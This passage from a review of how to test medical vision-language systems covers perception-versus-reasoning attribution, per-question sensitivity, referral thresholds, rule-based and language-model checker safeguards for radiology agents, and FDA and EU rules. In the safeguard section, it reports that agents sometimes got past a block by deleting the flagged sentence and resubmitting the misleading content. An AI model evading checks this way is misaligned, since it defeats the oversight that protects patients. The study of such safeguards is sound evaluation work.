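*What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026) fills in all four cells for a puzzle about animals. A VLM gets one picture that belongs to an unnamed category and up to five that do not, and has to decide whether a new picture belongs. Each animal has a shape, a skin or coat texture and a pattern, and only one of these defines the category. For example, if a plain, feathered camel belongs but a plain, feathered horse does not, the category must be camel-shaped animals.

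In the most relevant version, the VLM first chose the shape, texture and pattern of each picture from fixed lists. It then solved the puzzle from the text of these choices, without seeing the pictures. The reasoning is text-only and the questions are restricted, but the task is not clinical, and the same model reads the pictures and solves the puzzle.

| Model (balanced accuracy, %) | Own readings, own reasoning | Correct readings, own reasoning | Own readings, solver | Correct readings, solver |
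|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B | 68.1 | 95.9 | 71.8 | 100 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 71.4 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 100 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 45.0 | 46.0 | 78.0 | 100 |

The two larger models started with similar scores but need different fixes. InternVL gained 28 points from correct readings and four from the solver, while Qwen3-VL-32B gained six from correct readings and 11 from the solver. InternVL had identified the texture correctly in 63% of pictures, compared with 91% for Qwen. Of all 16 models, nine gained more from the solver and seven gained more from correct readings. A designer who replaces either part of a system should therefore repeat the tests.

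Poor reasoning can make poor vision hard to detect. Giving the smallest model correct readings of the pictures raised its score by one point when it did its own reasoning, but by 22 points when the solver did the reasoning. A designer who ran only the first test would wrongly conclude that the model read the pictures well.

The result also depends on the choice of solver. Misreadings sometimes left no single rule that fitted all the pictures. The solver in the table guesses when the remaining rules give different answers. When Ogata and colleagues instead counted every such puzzle as wrong, the solver's score with InternVL's readings fell from 71.8% to 45.9%, well below the score for InternVL's own reasoning. A solver for a medical system also needs a sensible way to handle contradictory replies, or the reasoner will look better than it is.

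Ogata and colleagues leave medical images to future work. They warn that converting pictures into text can itself affect a model's score. For example, Gemma 4 12B scored 61.0% when given the pictures but 55.3% when given a correct written list of their attributes.

### Errors that a stronger model can recover

Perfect replies and solvers are rarely available outside puzzles. *Perception or Reasoning?*, from October 2026, replaces them with two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-Luna. Its method, PARA (Perception and Reasoning Attribution), uses two tests to sort the questions that a VLM answered wrongly.

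An error is a recoverable perception error if the VLM answers correctly once it has a stronger model's description of the image. It is a recoverable reasoning error if a stronger model answers correctly from the VLM's own description, and also from the image. Each model writes its description without seeing the question.

If $F$ is the set of errors, and $P$ and $R$ are the recoverable perception and reasoning errors within it, PARA reports

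$$\frac{|P|}{|F|} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{|R|}{|F|}$$

An error can be recoverable through both perception and reasoning, so the shares do not have to add up to 100%. On the college-level questions in MMMU, 41% of Qwen3-VL-2B's errors were recoverable through perception and 64% through reasoning. The published figures imply that about 32% were recoverable in both ways and 27% in neither.

For the four VLMs tested, perception accounted for an average of 43% to 48% of errors across 17 benchmarks, and reasoning for 33% to 43%. A benchmark's subject did not reliably indicate its main difficulty. On MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning, all four VLMs had more recoverable perception errors than reasoning errors.

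PARA favours perception, however, because the VLM gets four attempts in the perception test (each of the two descriptions, with and without the image) and only two in the reasoning test. On a question with four options, four independent guesses include the right answer 68% of the time, and two include it 44% of the time. The real attempts are not independent guesses, but the extra ones still give perception an advantage. PARA also starts only from errors, so it does not count right answers that a new description would make wrong.

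The reasoning test assumes that a VLM's description contains most of what the VLM can see. The researchers checked this with the comparison described earlier, in which answering from the description instead of the image lowered scores by only 0.1 to 3.4 points on average. The two scores also rose and fell together across benchmarks, with a slope above 0.90, where 1 would mean that they changed by equal amounts.

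This check does not show that descriptions preserve subtle medical findings. None of the 17 benchmarks is dedicated to medical images, and a small average loss can hide a complete failure on a few questions. If 3% of questions depend on a faint detail that every description omits, average accuracy falls by at most three percentage points.

The closest medical evidence comes from GPT-5.1's diagnoses based on MedGemma's descriptions. It is inconclusive because MedGemma was close to guessing on two of the four tasks, which left little accuracy to lose. Comparing the two scores only on images with small or faint findings would be more useful.

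### Exact arithmetic and inexact measurements

Yao, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *MedVision*, trained a VLM to measure medical images by estimating the coordinates of landmarks, such as the two ends of a tumour, and then calculating a distance or an angle. They later trained it to hand the calculation to a program, which reduced the arithmetic error to zero.

| Measurement (average relative error, %) | Arithmetic error before | Measurement error before | Measurement error with exact arithmetic |
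|---|---|---|---|
| Distances | 1.4 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| Angles | 25.9 | 52.1 | 47.4 |
| Distances and angles together | 12.8 | 27.7 | 25.6 |
| Tumour or lesion size | 3.4 | 26.0 | 26.3 |

Exact arithmetic barely changed the measurements, so most of the error came from placing the landmarks. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of arithmetic, because the extra training also shifted the landmarks slightly. The study meets only the clinical condition, since one model both sees the image and does the reasoning. The result is still a warning to designers who plan to give a reasoner a calculator, because a calculator cannot correct a wrong coordinate.

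Yao and colleagues also tested whether the errors would change a clinical decision. They used published cutoffs to convert each of the model's measurements into a category, then compared it with the category from the true measurement. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their model scored 0.73 for the stage of kidney tumours but only 0.33 for the position of the upper jaw. The effect of an error depends on how close the true measurement is to a cutoff. With a cutoff of 4 cm, overestimating by 26% would move a 3.5 cm tumour into the next category but not a 2 cm one.

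### What a deployment test should record

Substitution helps a designer improve a system, but a hospital also needs to know how the system will perform on its own patients. An overall score is not enough to predict this, even if it covers only the vision tool. In this invented example, a vision tool answers three questions about each of 1,000 X-rays.

| Question | X-rays with the finding | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) | Accuracy (%) |
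|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the heart enlarged? | 200 | 95 | 98 | 97.4 |
| Is there fluid around the lungs? | 150 | 94 | 98 | 97.4 |
| Does a thin white line mark the edge of a lung? | 20 | 40 | 99 | 97.8 |

The tool is right 97.5% of the time overall, and it is most accurate on the question about the white line. But it misses 12 of the 20 lines, so a reasoner that relies on its answer to that question would miss most collapsed lungs. To detect this problem, a test must report sensitivity and specificity separately for each question.

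The test should also use the real prevalence of each finding. Here, only 2% of the X-rays show the white line, so only 8 of the tool's 18 "yes" answers are correct, despite its specificity of 99%. Adjusting results from a balanced test set to the real prevalence only partly solves the problem, because patients in a screening programme may have milder disease that is harder to see. Testing on consecutive patients from the hospital avoids both problems.

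The designer can measure stability by asking the tool each question in every wording the reasoner is likely to use. It helps to count changed answers separately for patients with and without the finding. Reversing two answer options changed MedGemma's replies about pneumonia only for patients who had the disease.

Refusals should also be counted separately. Suppose 50 patients have a finding, and the tool refuses to answer for ten of them and detects it in 36 of the other 40. Its sensitivity is 90% for the cases it answers but 72% for all patients with the finding. A hospital needs both figures to know how well the tool detects the finding when it answers and how many patients it identifies without help.

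A final test is needed to measure how much the template leaves out. A radiologist can read a sample of the X-rays without seeing the questions and list every finding that would affect treatment. The measure is the share of these findings that no permitted question covers, which cannot be determined from the tool's accuracy.

Tests that withhold or swap the tool's replies complete the picture, because they show whether the reasoner uses them at all.

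### How many cases are enough

A test with no misses does not prove that a tool never misses. If the true miss rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of no misses in $n$ positive cases is $(1-p)^n$. The highest miss rate still compatible with such a result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

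By the rule of three, no misses in 300 positive cases is compatible with a miss rate of about 1%. The wording experiment with MedGemma had 50 positive cases for each disease, so even a perfect score would be compatible with a miss rate of about 6%.

Only patients who have the finding count towards $n$. At a prevalence of 2%, a hospital would need about 15,000 consecutive X-rays to collect 300 positive cases. A practical compromise is to measure sensitivity on a collection with many positive cases and false alarms on consecutive patients. The rule applies to each question separately, and only to cases like those in the test. If nearly all 300 patients had a large collapse, the test would provide little evidence about sensitivity to small ones. Several X-rays of one patient also don't count as independent cases.

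### Referring uncertain cases to a clinician

A system can make fewer errors if it refers uncertain cases to a clinician. Coverage is the share of cases that it answers itself. Suppose a system sorts 1,000 cases by confidence. It makes five errors in the 500 cases it is most confident about, 15 in the next 300 and 40 in the last 200. Clinicians would make fewer errors on the more difficult cases, with 12 in the middle group and 20 in the last.

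| Cases the system answers | Coverage (%) | System's errors | Clinicians' errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100 | 60 (6% of its answers) | 0 | 60 |
| The 800 most confident | 80 | 20 (2.5%) | 20 | 40 |
| The 500 most confident | 50 | 5 (1%) | 32 | 37 |

Referring the 200 least confident cases prevents 20 errors. Referring another 300 lowers the system's own error rate from 2.5% to 1% but prevents only three more errors. A hospital with few radiologists would probably refer only the first 200 (80% coverage), although referring all 500 (50% coverage) looks much better if judged by the system's error rate alone.

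The kinds of error matter as well as their number. If the 800 answered cases included ten patients with the disease and the system missed eight of them, its error rate could still be 2.5%. The designer should therefore report sensitivity for the answered cases and choose the confidence threshold using patients who are not in the final test.

Letting a model decline to answer when its confidence is low helps only if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In tests by Wu and colleagues, agreement between repeated answers, used as a measure of confidence, barely separated them.

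### Fixed rules and a language-model checker

A designer can also add a safeguard that checks the reasoner's output before anyone acts on it. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared such safeguards in simulated radiology paperwork. Six language-model agents read invented patient records and wrote documents, such as a summary of who had been told about an urgent finding. The agents worked only with text and a fixed set of software functions, without images or a vision tool.

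Some records contained a plausible but misleading statement, such as a letter that placed a collapsed lung on the wrong side. Each agent worked under three conditions: with basic access permissions only, with 11 fixed rules added, and with the rules plus a language-model checker. The rules covered checks such as whether a cited document existed and was current. The checker compared each proposed entry with the records.

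| Safeguards | Runs with at least one high-severity error (%) | Blocked actions that were actually acceptable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4 | none blocked |
| Fixed rules | 16.7 | 64 |
| Fixed rules and checker | 13.2 | 68 |

Together, the safeguards removed about a third of the high-severity errors. The reduction from the rules alone could be due to chance, while the further reduction from the checker was statistically clearer. Nobody tested the checker without the rules, so we can't tell from this study which would work better alone. As in the example with 200 X-rays, the effect of one safeguard may depend on whether the other is in place.

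About two-thirds of the blocks stopped an acceptable action. This did not measurably reduce the number of tasks completed, because the agents could revise and try again, but in a hospital each block could take up a clinician's time. A high-severity error remained in 41 of the 170 runs with at least one justified block, sometimes because the agent deleted the blocked sentence and resubmitted the misleading content.

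With both safeguards, 17.4% of the runs with a misleading statement still ended in a high-severity error. The agents opened the misleading document equally often whether or not the run ended in such an error, so they had usually misjudged the statement rather than overlooked it. Using a stronger model as the checker, which was tested with two agents, did not reduce errors further.

Eminovic and colleagues conclude that the remaining danger is content that satisfies every rule but is wrong. A vision tool's false "no" is an example. A rule can confirm that the question was permitted and the reply had the right form, and a checker can confirm that the diagnosis follows from the replies, but neither can detect the mistake without evidence from outside the transcript.

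### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has binding requirements for some imaging software. According to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026), one order places programs that analyse images from a swallowed capsule camera in class II, the middle of three risk classes. The order also sets special controls for risks such as algorithm failure and false positives.

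Requirements for systems built on language models are less settled. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a January 2025 draft, recommends what developers of AI devices should submit, but it is nonbinding and marked as not for implementation. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring after it. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The discussion paper contains 26 questions, including some about agentic systems, the category closest to a reasoner that uses tools.

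The paper suggests judging a device's risk by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports both criteria. Under them, a system that sent patients home would need stronger evidence than one that drafted notes for a radiologist. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* reports that testing before sale would combine benchmarks with confirmation in clinical use.

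The paper also considers letting the developer of a general-purpose model file information about it with the FDA. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that such a filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, so a company selling a device that uses the model as its reasoner would still have to demonstrate the device's safety and effectiveness itself.

Updating the vision tool can change how the reasoner performs. FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans in which a manufacturer specifies future changes to an AI device in advance. For a two-part system, it would make sense for such a plan to include a test of the whole system whenever one part changes.

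In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires a clinical evaluation and software that is reliable and gives repeatable results. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment before sale. Developers of high-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, state it in the instructions for use and allow for human oversight. A company that supplies a component, such as a vision tool, must agree in writing with the developer on what information and technical access it will provide. Neither law sets a minimum sensitivity for each question or requires developers to measure the tool's errors separately from the reasoner's.
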